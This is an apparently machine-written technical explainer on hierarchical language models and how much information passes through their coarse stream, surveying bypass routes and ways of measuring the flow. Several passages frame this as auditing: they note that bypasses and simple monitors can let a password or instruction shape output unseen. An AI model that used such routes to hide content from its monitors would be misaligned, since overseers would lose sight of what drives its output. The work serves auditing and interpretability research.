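# Measuring how much information flows through the coarse stream of a hierarchical language model

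## What is the coarse stream, and by which routes does text reach a prediction?

A hierarchical language model is a neural network that predicts text on two levels. It groups the text into patches, each a few bytes or word pieces long. A large network, the global model, runs once per patch and relates the patches to one another. A second, usually smaller network, the local decoder, predicts the individual bytes or word pieces inside the next patch. The coarse stream is the sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one per patch, that the global model passes to the local decoder.

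The coarse stream is an attractive place to inspect such a model because it holds far fewer vectors than the text has bytes, and most of the model's computation goes into producing them. But an auditor can learn about the model's behaviour from the coarse stream only if the relevant information passes through it. Many designs also give the local decoder a bypass, a route by which earlier text reaches it without going through the global model. If a password or an instruction takes that route, a monitor on the coarse stream can miss it even when the output depends on it completely. The routes differ considerably between models, so an auditor has to know which ones a model has before measuring anything.

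### Bytes, tokens and bits per byte

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An English letter takes one byte, and a Chinese character usually takes three. Most language models work on tokens, which are frequent strings from a fixed vocabulary, rather than directly on bytes. A separate component, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, averages about 4.6 bytes per token on the English web text that Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) used for training in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*.

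The model's task is the same whether the text is split into bytes or tokens. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next unit, and training raises the probability of the one that follows. To generate text, the model samples a unit from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

Bits per byte (BPB) measures how well it does this. A byte to which the model gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits of surprise: one bit at p = 1/2, eight bits at p = 1/256, which is the price of a blind guess. BPB is the average over a text of N bytes:

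BPB = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A lower score in bits per byte (BPB) is better. For a token model, BPB is the total surprise of all the tokens divided by the number of bytes they spell, which puts models with different units on the same scale. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) uses BPB because perplexity, the more common score, makes sense only for a fixed tokenizer.

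Although BPB puts models on a shared scale, a gap between two models' scores means little unless both scored the same bytes with the same context. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained a hierarchical byte model, LOCAL64, and a token model on the same text in the same order. The token model scored 0.600 BPB on code when both models saw the same span of context, clearly better than LOCAL64. The same checkpoint scored 0.843 on windows longer than those it was trained on, which would have made it clearly worse than LOCAL64.

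One more piece of background concerns the networks themselves. Most of them are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector at each position of its input and sends it through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

new vector = old vector + update(old vector, vectors at earlier positions)

The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the feed-forward step works on each position alone. State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a fixed-size state carried from position to position. A word can influence a prediction a thousand bytes later only if some operation moves information about it between positions, so mapping the routes means listing these operations and what each can reach.

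### One prediction, followed through MEGABYTE

Most later models start from the design in *MEGABYTE* (Yu, Simig and colleagues, 2023). *MEGABYTE* argues that most bytes are easy to predict, such as the end of a word once its first letters are known, so running a large network at every byte wastes computation. In a model of GPT-3's size, more than 98% of the computation goes into the feed-forward layers that run at each position, and a network that runs once per patch can have much larger ones for the same amount of computation. The patch size for text is eight bytes, and the main text model has 758 million parameters in the global model and 262 million in the local one.

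The sentence "The cat sat on the mat." with a space after it fills exactly three patches: "The cat ", "sat on t" and "he mat. ". Counting from zero, the "m" of "mat" is byte 19, at position 3 of patch 2. The model predicts this byte as follows.

The patch embedder looks up a vector for each byte, adds a vector that encodes the byte's position, and concatenates the eight results into one long vector per patch. This step loses no information, because each byte has its own section of the long vector.

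The model then shifts the sequence of patch vectors one place to the right, putting a trained padding vector in the empty first place and dropping the last patch. The place for patch 2 now holds the embedding of patch 1, "sat on t". Without the shift, the global model's output for patch 2 would depend on patch 2 itself, including the "m" that the local decoder has to predict. The decoder could copy the "m", so the training loss would collapse, but the model would be useless for generation, where the "m" does not exist yet.

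The global model then processes the shifted sequence. It is a transformer with a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Its output for patch 2 depends on "The cat sat on t" and nothing later. This output is one element of the coarse stream.

It is as wide as the eight byte embeddings together. The model cuts it into eight slices, one for each byte position in the patch, so position 3 gets its own slice rather than a copy of a common vector. A learned matrix projects each slice down to the width of the local decoder. The model then adds an embedding of the preceding byte, here the space after "the", to the projected slice.

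Finally, the local decoder, a second, smaller transformer, runs over the patch. At position 3 it can attend to positions 0 to 3, which give it access to the bytes "h", "e" and space and the first four slices. It outputs a probability for each of the 256 byte values, and a good model assigns a fairly high probability to "m".

The "h" at position 0 is a more informative case. It has no earlier byte in its patch, so the decoder gets a trained padding vector in place of a preceding byte. (The compact equation in the paper would instead insert the last byte of the previous patch, letting that byte bypass the coarse stream, but Yu and colleagues' description calls for padding.) All of the decoder's information about the text must then come from the coarse stream. Because the patch boundary falls in the middle of "the", the coarse stream must convey that the text so far ends in a "t" that begins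 a word. Fixed patches constantly force the coarse stream to carry such small details alongside any information about cats from the global model.

### Routes around the global model

The clearest case is *Block Transformer* (Ho, Bae and colleagues, 2024), which works on tokens and groups four of them into a block, roughly 18 bytes of English at GPT-2's rate. Its global model turns the preceding blocks into a "context embedding", and a learned projection converts this into a few extra vectors at the front of the next block. The local decoder attends to those vectors and to the tokens of its own block. Ho and colleagues call the context embedding the "sole source" of information on earlier blocks, and the way the model handles prompts supports this. Given a long prompt, the local decoder can skip all of it except the most recent block, which would be impossible if any later prediction needed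 the decoder's own processing of earlier tokens.

The local decoder can be powerful even without a bypass. Ho and colleagues found that, at each of the three model sizes they tried, prediction was best when the two networks had equal numbers of parameters. But the decoder gets information about the distant past only through the context embedding.

MEGABYTE has an optional bypass, which Yu and colleagues named cross-patch attention, that lets each layer of the local decoder also attend to the last few positions of the previous patch. A single layer reaches back at most eight bytes, but the reach grows with depth because the previous patch's vectors have already attended, one layer lower, to the patch before it. In an 18-layer local decoder, the depth Yu and colleagues list for their 262-million-parameter one, information could in principle travel 18 patches, or 144 bytes. They found that the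 model did about as well on text without this option, so it may carry little in practice.

LOCAL64 is designed to have a wider bypass. Its patches hold four bytes, and the global state for one patch conditions all four bytes of the next. A two-layer local decoder also attends over a sliding window of 64 bytes that crosses patch boundaries. With two layers, the reach is 2 · 64 − 1 = 127 bytes, or about 32 patches. This is about 6% of the 2,048-byte training context, but it includes the bytes that matter most for the spelling and syntax of the next word. The local decoder has 19.4 million parameters, compared with 327.4 million in the global model.

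In the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) of Pagnoni and colleagues, patches vary in length. A small auxiliary model estimates how uncertain the next byte is, and a new patch begins where the uncertainty is high. Patches average about 4.5 bytes in their main 8-billion-parameter model and up to 8 in other versions. A local encoder first computes a vector for each byte. These byte vectors feed into the patches and also serve as the starting point of the local decoder, which then attends to the patch vectors. Each byte vector mixes in embeddings of the preceding three to eight bytes, and the local layers attend over windows of 512 bytes that can cross patch boundaries. At 4.5 bytes per patch, one window spans over a hundred patches. For many predictions, the decoder may therefore not need the global model to supply information about the recent text.

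BLT's bypass depends on the version. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that starts from byte embeddings taken from a lookup table rather than from the encoder's final vectors. Earlier bytes still reach this decoder through its own attention, but the encoder's processing of them does not. Blocking the encoder's vectors would therefore cut a major route in one version and nothing in the other, so experimenters need to check the code for the particular checkpoint. The paper also explains how BLT avoids leakage when patches vary in length. Each byte position reads the output vector of the previous patch, except the last position in a patch, which may read its own patch's vector because it predicts the first byte of the next patch.

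H-Net, the model of Hwang and colleagues, learns its patch boundaries during training and arrives at about 4.7 bytes per patch, or 7 in a version with two nested levels. It has an explicit connection from encoder to decoder. At each byte the decoder's input is the sum of two terms, the expanded output of the global model and a linear projection of the encoder's vector for that byte:

decoder input = expand(global output) + Linear(encoder output)

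The projection starts near zero, so the route is almost shut at first and opens only as far as proves useful in training. Hwang and colleagues want it open, and they normalise the output of each network partly so that the global model's vectors do not drown out the encoder's fine detail. The encoder and decoder consist mainly of Mamba-2 layers, which run on every byte and carry a state forward, so the bypass has no fixed limit on how far back it reaches. A trace of something ten thousand bytes back could in principle survive in that state, though the state's limited size makes a verbatim copy of the whole text unlikely.

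NCP-ArchPreview has the largest bypass. In *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, the Intern-NCP Team (2026) split a complete 32-layer language model, OLMo-3-7B, after layer 16 and placed an 8-layer "concept module" alongside it. This module averages the residual stream over groups of four tokens, predicts a vector for the next group, and adds the prediction to the residual stream of the upper 16 layers. The bypass is therefore an entire language model with attention over up to 8,192 tokens, and the coarse stream supplements it. The concept module's internal layers also have separate connections to the upper token layers, so intercepting only the predicted vector would miss part of what the module sends.

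*TurboMamba* (Zhang, 2026) offers some evidence of how much a small bypass can reduce the loss. Zhang started from a plain model with four-token blocks and no bypass, then added direct access to the last token of the previous block, a mixture with the frequencies of the last 128 tokens, and a small correction to the output scores. Unusually, the frequency route skips even the local decoder and goes straight into the final probabilities. Together the additions cut the loss by 0.426 nats per token, about 0.6 bits. The global model had already processed the last token, so the coarse vector evidently did not deliver it in a form that the decoder could use fully. But Zhang tested the three additions together, the output correction is not a bypass, and the models had three million parameters and at most three minutes of training each. Larger models might learn to pass the last token along without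 a bypass.

| Model | Patch | Bypass around the global model | Reach of the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Transformer | 4 tokens | None | None |
| MEGABYTE (text) | 8 bytes | None in the basic form | None |
| MEGABYTE with cross-patch attention | 8 bytes | Local attention to the end of the previous patch | One patch per local layer |
| TurboMamba | 4 tokens | Previous block's last token; counts of recent tokens | 1 token; 128 tokens |
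| LOCAL64 | 4 bytes | Sliding local attention | 127 bytes |
| BLT | About 4.5 to 8 bytes on average | Encoder's byte vectors; local attention | 512 bytes per local layer |
| H-Net | About 4.7 bytes (one level), 7 (two levels) | Encoder-to-decoder connection; recurrent decoder | No fixed limit |
| NCP-ArchPreview | 4 tokens | Full token-level language model | Whole context |

In every row, the decoder also receives the earlier bytes or tokens of the patch it is writing. Like a bypass, these give it a source for the prediction other than the coarse stream, but they don't meet the table's definition of a bypass because the global model has not processed them yet.

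The table lists the routes that a model's architecture permits, but whether a trained model uses them has to be tested. H-Net's connection, for example, is initialized near zero, so it carries very little when training begins. The local attention that carries raw bytes across a boundary also carries older coarse vectors. In LOCAL64, each position in the 64-byte window contains the global state that conditioned it, so a prediction draws on many coarse vectors at once, and removing only the latest leaves the others in place.

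The term "coarse stream" is ambiguous in models with more than two levels. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (Egli, Manica and Born, 2025) extends MEGABYTE to any number of stages, each of which embeds the raw bytes anew and passes its output down to the next. In a three-stage model, the middle stage therefore helps produce the coarse stream if the stream is measured at the input to the local decoder, but is a bypass if the stream is measured at the output of the top stage. Any report of a measurement has to state the level at which the stream was measured.

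### Streams from the past, and latents that encode the target

In all the models so far, the coarse stream is a function of past text alone. This is true even of NCP-ArchPreview, whose concept module trains against vectors that the model computes from the upcoming tokens. The model uses those vectors only as the target in the loss, and the token stream receives a prediction made from earlier groups.

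A different family of models trains its coarse vectors by encoding the text that the decoder is about to write. During training, the encoder in *Cola2* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compresses each span of the target text, two tokens on average, into a "latent" of 64 numbers, and the decoder learns to recover the tokens from it. Given the true latent, the decoder gets more than 99.5% of the tokens right, but this doesn't show that it can predict text, because the latent was computed from those same tokens.

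The difference shows in a formula that Guo and colleagues use. Write C for the earlier text, Y for the text to come and Z for the coarse vectors. The uncertainty about Y then splits into two parts:

H(Y | C) = I(Y; Z | C) + H(Y | C, Z)

The first term on the right is the information Z provides about Y beyond what the earlier text C provides, and the second is the uncertainty about Y that remains given both. If the model computes Z from C alone, without randomness, the first term is zero because Z contains no information that is not already in C. The local decoder may still need Z, because it receives only part of C directly, perhaps only a few bytes. If the model computes Z from Y, the first term can be nearly as large as the whole uncertainty about Y given C, and it then measures how well the encoder copies Y.

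At generation time there is no Y to encode. Instead, Cola2 uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a latent in a series of steps, to propose latents based on earlier ones, and the decoder writes tokens from the proposal. A proposed latent contains information about the coming text that the earlier text does not, because it includes the outcome of a random draw that the decoder then follows. Once the tokens are written, the encoder re-encodes them, and the model stores the resulting latents, which describe text that already exists, as its history in place of the proposed ones.

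Cola2 also has a bypass, because its decoder attends to all earlier tokens. In the chosen training mix, the latent was missing for 40% of the blocks and noisy for another 40%, so the decoder had to learn to write without a reliable latent. To learn what Cola2 is about to write, an auditor would have to read the proposals before the decoder acts on them, and even the proposals only partly determine the text.

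## Which quantity should count as information throughput?

The phrase "how much information flows through the coarse stream" has at least five reasonable meanings, and a model can score high on one and zero on another. All of them build on entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948.

### Entropy and mutual information

Let Y be the next patch. Its entropy is the average surprise, in bits, of a predictor that assigns every possible patch its true probability:

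H(Y) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, a uniformly random byte has eight, and a certain outcome has none. A model with the wrong probabilities has an average surprise higher than the entropy, so the entropy per byte of text is the lowest BPB a model can achieve on average.

The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for a predictor that has seen X. Mutual information is the difference that seeing X makes:

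I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

It is never negative, and it is symmetric: seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about X by the same amount. Conditional mutual information is the corresponding difference for a predictor that already has something else, L:

I(Y; X | L) = H(Y | L) − H(Y | L, X)

X is the past text, and L is everything that reaches the decoder by routes other than the coarse stream. H without brackets is the coarse vector, or all the coarse vectors together if the decoder reads several. At the start of a patch, L is empty in the basic form of MEGABYTE but includes the last 127 bytes in LOCAL64.

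### Five candidates

Capacity is the most information the vector could carry. It depends only on the vector's format, so a vector of sixteen binary values can carry at most sixteen bits, however the model uses it.

Stored information, I(X; H), is the amount of information the vector holds about the past text. If the global model is deterministic, the text determines the vector, so this quantity equals the vector's entropy. It counts everything the vector holds, including details that no later prediction needs, such as the spelling of a name from two pages back.

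Predictive information, I(Y; H), is how much the coarse vector alone reduces uncertainty about the next patch. Conditional predictive information is how much it reduces the uncertainty that is left after L:

I(Y; H | L) = H(Y | L) − H(Y | L, H)

The last candidate is what the trained decoder in fact uses. A vector can contain the answer while the decoder ignores it. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, makes this distinction for ordinary transformers by splitting the excess loss into information that the representation lost and error by the part of the network that makes the prediction. For a hierarchical model the same split looks like this:

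decoder's average surprise = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | L, H) + decoder error

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect use of the whole past text. The middle term is the relevant information in the past text that neither H nor L preserved. The remainder is the extra loss from a decoder that makes poor use of what it received. A high loss therefore doesn't show that the coarse vector is uninformative, because decoder error could account for all the loss above the first term.

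Neither form of predictive information, I(Y; H) or I(Y; H | L), can exceed the stored information, which cannot exceed capacity. Either form can be larger than the other, as two examples with single bits show.

### Copies and combinations

Suppose Y is a fair coin flip and H and L each contain a copy of it. The coarse vector H predicts Y perfectly, so I(Y; H) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. But L alone also predicts Y perfectly, so H(Y | L) and H(Y | L, H) are both zero and I(Y; H | L) = 0.

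Now suppose that H and L are independent fair bits and that Y = L XOR H, so Y is 1 exactly when the two bits differ. Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of H, so I(Y; H) = 0. Given L, Y has one bit of uncertainty, and knowing H removes it, so I(Y; H | L) = 1.

Text easily produces the XOR case. Suppose half of a set of documents state that Ann lives in Paris and Bob in Rome, and the other half state the reverse. Much later, each document names one of the two at random and then gives that person's city. If the coarse vector holds the pairing and the bypass holds only the name, neither alone predicts the city, but together they determine it. Any fact that the model has to look up using a recent cue has this structure to some degree.

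| Quantity | Copies: H = L = Y | Combination: Y = L XOR H |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | At least 1 bit | At least 1 bit |
| Stored information, I(X; H) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Predictive information, I(Y; H) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Conditional predictive information, I(Y; H \| L) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| What the decoder uses | Anything from none of H to all of it | All of H, if it predicts Y correctly |

The bottom row matters most to an auditor. With two copies available, training might produce a decoder that reads only H. Removing H would then ruin the decoder's predictions, even though H adds no information to what L supplies. The decoder's use of H can therefore exceed H's conditional predictive information as well as fall short of it, and only an intervention on the running model can show which copy the decoder reads. The combination case creates a different problem, because H alone gives a monitor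 no information about the output, even though every correct prediction depends on H.

It also follows that no unique percentage of the information "goes through" the coarse stream. The total that both sources provide is

I(Y; L, H) = I(Y; L) + I(Y; H | L) = I(Y; H) + I(Y; L | H)

and the share of each source depends on which one comes first in the sum. With copies, whichever comes first gets the whole bit, and with XOR whichever comes second does. Putting L first is a choice. It suits the question of what the global model adds to a decoder that has its other routes anyway.

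### Dividing the total among the bytes of a patch

The decoder writes a patch one byte at a time, and each byte it has written becomes available for the next prediction. If the patch consists of the bytes Y₁ to Yₙ, the chain rule for mutual information divides the total accordingly:

I(Y; H | L) = Σᵢ I(Yᵢ; H | L, Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the drop in uncertainty about one byte when the decoder gets H in addition to L and the earlier bytes of the patch. Dividing the sum by n puts it on the same scale as bits per byte (BPB).

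For example, suppose L leaves four equally likely two-letter words and H identifies the right one, which provides two bits. If the words are "at", "by", "in" and "to", the first letter determines the word, so the first byte gets both bits and the second gets none. If the words are "an", "at", "in" and "it", the first letter only halves the options, so each byte gets one bit. The coarse vector supplies two bits in both cases, but measuring only the second byte would give zero bits for the first set of words and one bit for the second.

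The terms will often shrink steadily through the patch as the earlier bytes make the coarse vector redundant, but the chain rule does not require this. In the example of Ann and Bob, if the name falls inside the patch, the coarse vector becomes useful for predicting the city only after the decoder has written the name.

### What processing can and cannot add

The data processing inequality states that no computation on X can increase the information about Y:

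I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

A predictor that has X can compute f(X), so f(X) gives it no new information. The same holds if f adds random noise that is independent of Y. The coarse vector that the global model produces therefore cannot contain any information about the next patch that the past text lacked, and rounding the vector or adding noise to it can only lose information.

Guo and colleagues use this inequality to describe Cola2's training on noisy and missing latents: the more degraded the latent, the more uncertainty the decoder has to resolve from other sources. They also divide the information in the latent further. If S stands for the high-level meaning of the text Y, their decomposition is

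H(Y | C) = I(S; Z | C) + I(Y; Z | S, C) + H(Y | C, Z)

where C is the earlier text and Z the latents, as before. The terms are the latents' information about the meaning, their information about the wording beyond the meaning, and the uncertainty left to the decoder. Dividing the first term by the number of latents gives what Guo and colleagues call semantic density. This would be an excellent thing to know about any coarse stream, since an auditor cares more about meaning than about spelling. But S has no operational definition, and they present the density as a design aim, which they do not estimate in training.

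A coarse stream computed only from the past adds no information to the full earlier text, so I(Y; H | L) can miss the stream's contribution when the bypass is very wide. In NCP-ArchPreview, the upper token layers can attend to everything from which the concept module computes its prediction. The prediction is therefore a function of L, and I(Y; H | L) is exactly zero, however much the module improves the model's predictions. This happens because Shannon's quantities don't account for the computation needed to use information, and a predictor given L could in principle do the concept module's computation itself.

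### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, address this by restricting the predictor. Choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. The usable entropy is the lowest average surprise that any member of the family achieves:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

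The usable information is again a difference, here between the best member of V without the input and the best one with it:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The family V must include predictors that ignore the input, so the result is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

Mutual information and usable information can differ greatly. If the global model encrypted each coarse vector with RSA, a public-key cipher, before passing it on, I(Y; H) would not change, because unlimited computing time would be enough to break the cipher. But a small local decoder could not break it, so the usable information for that decoder would be about zero. Decrypting the vector would restore the usable information to its old value.

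Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully says that processing makes existing information more usable without creating any, so the inequality still holds for Shannon information. Under either description, computation can increase the measured quantity. TurboMamba's coarse vector probably contains information that the decoder cannot use, since the decoder apparently could not fully extract the previous block's last token from it.

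The conditional version comes from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*. Their baseline takes the place of L here:

I_V(H → Y | L) = H_V(Y | L) − H_V(Y | L, H)

To estimate it, they train one predictor on the baseline plus the vector of interest, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of that vector. A more common practice was to test each source by itself and subtract the scores, which penalises a vector for lacking information the baseline already supplies. In ELMo, an older recurrent language model, subtraction gave 0.20 bits about a word's part of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. The conditional estimates were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers was therefore loss of information that the word embedding could provide anyway. The effect is small here, but it could be much larger for a coarse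 stream beside a wide bypass.

The conditional usable information depends on the choice of family V. In the XOR example, it is zero if V contains only linear classifiers that turn a weighted sum of their inputs into a probability. No weighted sum separates the four cases, so the best such classifier assigns probability one half to each outcome. If V instead contains networks with one small hidden layer, which can compute XOR, the conditional usable information is one bit.

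Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. One family that Xu and colleagues discuss predicts a continuous target linearly, with Gaussian errors of fixed size. Under this family, multiplying the target by a constant *a* multiplies the usable information by *a*², although a change of units should not create information. This is a defect for continuous targets, but it does not affect the next patch, because bytes are discrete symbols and the score is the log-probability of the correct byte.

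For a hierarchical model, the most sensible definition of throughput is conditional usable information, with networks of the local decoder's architecture as the family V. It counts information that the global model's computation makes usable and excludes what the decoder could get just as easily from the bypass. It also relates directly to prediction loss, which experimenters can measure. But it depends on the class of readers as well as the vector. An auditor's monitor is often a much simpler reader than the decoder, so a vector with two usable bits for the decoder may have none for the monitor.

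The definition also averages over text, so it can hide a single byte that reveals a password. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates a pointwise version that scores individual cases. The score is negative when the predictor would have done better on that case by ignoring the input.

### Why not estimate mutual information directly?

Estimating mutual information directly would avoid the choice of a family. The usual method is to run the model on many texts, collect the vectors and estimate from this sample how strongly they depend on the text. This method has an immediate problem when the vectors are continuous and the network is deterministic.

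*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows why the mutual information between a feed-forward network's input and an internal vector usually doesn't reflect what the network has learned. If the input is continuous, the mutual information is infinite for common choices of network. If the input is discrete, as text is, different inputs almost always produce different vectors, though they may differ only in a distant decimal place. The vector then identifies the input, so the mutual information equals the input's entropy. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is 12 bits both before and after training.

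Estimating the information about the target by counting has the same problem. Suppose an experimenter collects a million coarse vectors, all different, with the patch that followed each one. Every vector in this sample occurs with exactly one next patch, so the counts imply that the vectors predict the text perfectly. Replacing each vector with a random fingerprint of its context would give the same result.

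Many studies therefore use binning, which rounds each number in the vector to one of a few intervals so that similar vectors fall together. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates the effect of interval width with 512 data points in four equally common classes. With intervals of a suitable width, the estimate is two bits, which is enough to separate the classes. With very wide intervals, nearly all the points share a bin and the estimate is close to zero. With very narrow ones, each point has its own bin, and the estimated information about the input is log₂ 512 = 9 bits, the logarithm of the dataset's size. The result therefore depends partly on the width the experimenter chooses. Geiger adds that binned estimates need not obey the data processing inequality, so a later layer can appear to contain more information than the layer it was computed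 from.

Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that binned estimates measure how tightly the vectors cluster, which may be worth knowing but isn't a number of bits transmitted. They added Gaussian noise inside the network during training and use, so that very fine differences between vectors disappear. The mutual information then becomes finite and depends on what the network learned. Moderate noise hardly affected accuracy on a digit-recognition task, raising the number of errors from 50 to 51. Estimating the information was much harder. The number of samples their method needs grows exponentially with the length of the vector, and for one estimate in a small network their theory required four billion. Four million was enough in practice, but coarse vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

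A better estimator would not fully remove the difficulty. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that any method for computing a high-confidence lower bound from N samples, without assumptions about the data, can hardly ever give a bound above 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The argument resembles the birthday problem. If a source has far more than N² equally likely outcomes, a sample of N will probably contain no repeats, and it then looks just like a sample from a source with vastly more outcomes. The bound therefore has to be low enough to hold for the smaller source.

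With a million samples the limit is about 47 bits, and guaranteeing 200 bits would take about 10²⁹ samples. No such guarantee is therefore practical for showing that a coarse vector stores hundreds of bits about the past text. The limit matters less for prediction, because an eight-byte patch has at most 64 bits of entropy and an English one has far fewer.

### Replacing vectors with discrete codes

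Two recent studies of ordinary transformers make the problem smaller by replacing each vector with a coarse label or distribution before they measure anything.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train a separate vector-quantised autoencoder to compress a whole block of internal vectors into one entry of a codebook with 64 to 1,024 entries. They then compute mutual information from how often pairs of codes occur together. In models trained on an artificial grammar, the mutual information between the prompt's internal vectors and the model's later state was highest at the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that ten tokens later. When the task was to find a path through a graph, it stayed high for later steps and sometimes rose, which suggests that these models had worked out part of the path before writing it.

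Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested the method on data with a known amount of mutual information, and it ranked the cases correctly with every codebook size they tried. But the absolute values mean little, because a codebook with 64 entries cannot carry more than six bits, whatever the original vectors contain. In the path task, one of 256 codes had to represent about 591,000 numbers, and the typical reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original. The researchers therefore compare only values from the same setting.

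Their conditional estimate also measures the wrong quantity. They wanted the information that earlier positions add to the last one, which by the chain rule is the information from all the positions together minus the information from the last position alone. Their formula instead subtracts the information from the earlier positions, which gives what the last position adds to them. In a hierarchical model, the same mistake would swap the contributions of the coarse stream and the bypass.

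Estimating information from counts is also biased upward, because two unrelated codes will coincide in some pattern by chance and the estimate counts that pattern as information. For codebooks of sizes K₁ and K₂ and N samples, the bias is roughly (K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. With codebooks of 1,024 and 64 entries, it is about 0.05 bits for a million samples and over four bits for ten thousand.

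In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) use softer bins, which require little enough compute to work on models with 32 billion parameters. They place 100 reference points at random on a sphere and assign each internal vector to all of them in proportion to how closely their directions match. They average these assignments over many vectors to get a distribution over the 100 points, then compute its entropy. To measure the information about a token, they compare this entropy with the average entropy among vectors that share the same token. They then use the chain rule to isolate what the preceding token adds, and extend this to sequences of up to four tokens.

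Most of the information that Conklin and colleagues could measure in the OLMo2 models concerned the last few tokens. If coarse vectors resemble the internal vectors of ordinary transformers in this respect, much of what they store may duplicate what even a narrow bypass carries. Stored information would then greatly overstate what the coarse stream adds. But the method discards the length of each vector, and sequences of more than four tokens are too rare to count, so it is unlikely to detect the long-range content that a global model is meant to carry. Using 50 reference points instead of 100 also changed the values, though not the overall trend during training. Conklin and colleagues do not claim to recover the true entropy, and they hold the data constant so that they can compare models.

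McAllester and Stratos recommend a different method, which needs neither bins nor codes. It trains one predictor of Y without the vector and another with it, then takes the difference between their losses. This difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, because each loss exceeds the corresponding entropy by an unknown amount. But it can reach large values with a realistic number of samples, and if both predictors also receive L, it estimates the conditional usable information.

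## How many bits could one patch vector hold?

Capacity follows from a model's specification, without running the model. For a vector of *d* numbers stored in *b* bits each, it is at most *d* · *b* bits. Dividing by the number of bytes the vector serves makes models with different patches or tokens comparable:

nominal capacity per byte = width · bits per number / bytes per vector

The result is only nominal because the formula treats every pattern of bits as usable.

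### LOCAL64 beside its token twin

Maliyawala and Lisal's two models suit this calculation because both have the same 26-layer backbone, with vectors 1,024 numbers wide. LOCAL64 uses one coarse vector for every four bytes, or 256 numbers per byte. The token model uses one vector per token, and its training tokens averaged about 3.44 bytes, so it has about 298 numbers per byte. Measured in numbers per byte, the coarse stream is only 14% narrower than the corresponding stream in an ordinary token model.

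The average covers a wide range across kinds of text. Token counts on the validation data imply 266 numbers per byte for prose, 323 for mathematics and 577 for code. The token model's lead in bits per byte (BPB) rose in the same order, at 4.9%, 6.1% and 9.3%. LOCAL64's narrower stream may not be the only cause, because shorter tokens also mean more runs of the backbone per byte. On code, the token model therefore had more computation as well as more width.

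At 16 bits per number, a LOCAL64 coarse vector has 16,384 nominal bits. The next patch is four raw bytes, or 32 bits, so the vector has 512 times as many bits as it needs to encode that patch. The whole training context is 2,048 raw bytes, which is also 16,384 bits, so one coarse vector could in principle hold a verbatim copy of it.

The real ceiling is somewhat lower. Both models use bf16, a 16-bit number format with eight exponent bits. LOCAL64's global model ends in a normalisation step that keeps its outputs at roughly one scale, so most exponents hardly ever occur. If the outputs followed a standard normal distribution, each number would carry between ten and eleven bits. That still leaves over 10,000 bits per vector, and ordinary text needs far fewer than eight bits per byte. At LOCAL64's overall score of 0.963 BPB, an ideal compressor would shrink 2,048 bytes of average text to about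 1,970 bits.

Width alone also doesn't determine how much information survives noise. In *AURORA-LM* (2026), latents of 128 to 1,024 numbers all allowed nearly perfect reconstruction when clean, but the narrow ones failed much sooner under noise. The later section on noising and compression covers this.

### MEGABYTE's slices

MEGABYTE also has 256 numbers per byte. Yu and colleagues list a global width of 2,048 for their main text model, which uses eight-byte patches. Their parameter count confirms that 2,048 is the width of the whole patch vector, not of one slice. A transformer layer of width D has about 12D² parameters, so 14 layers of width 2,048 have about 705 million, close to the 758 million reported. If each slice were 2,048 wide, the global model would have about 45 billion parameters.

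LOCAL64's decoder has all 1,024 numbers in the patch vector from the start of the patch, while MEGABYTE's starts with a slice of 256 numbers, or 4,096 nominal bits, and has access to all 2,048 only at the eighth byte. A matrix converts the slice to the local width of 1,024, but it cannot add information because the result still varies in at most 256 directions.

The coarse stream is therefore narrowest at the first byte, where the decoder depends on it most. This hardly matters for text, because 4,096 bits are plenty for one byte. The version for 256-by-256-pixel images has far fewer. Its global model is 768 wide and its patches hold 192 bytes, which leaves four numbers, or 64 nominal bits, for the first byte.

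### NCP-ArchPreview's codebooks

A stream of discrete codes can have a much lower ceiling. The concept module in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* builds each predicted vector from 32 codebooks, which are learned lists of 128 short vectors. If the module chose one entry from each list, it would make 32 choices of seven bits:

32 · log₂ 128 = 224 bits per concept

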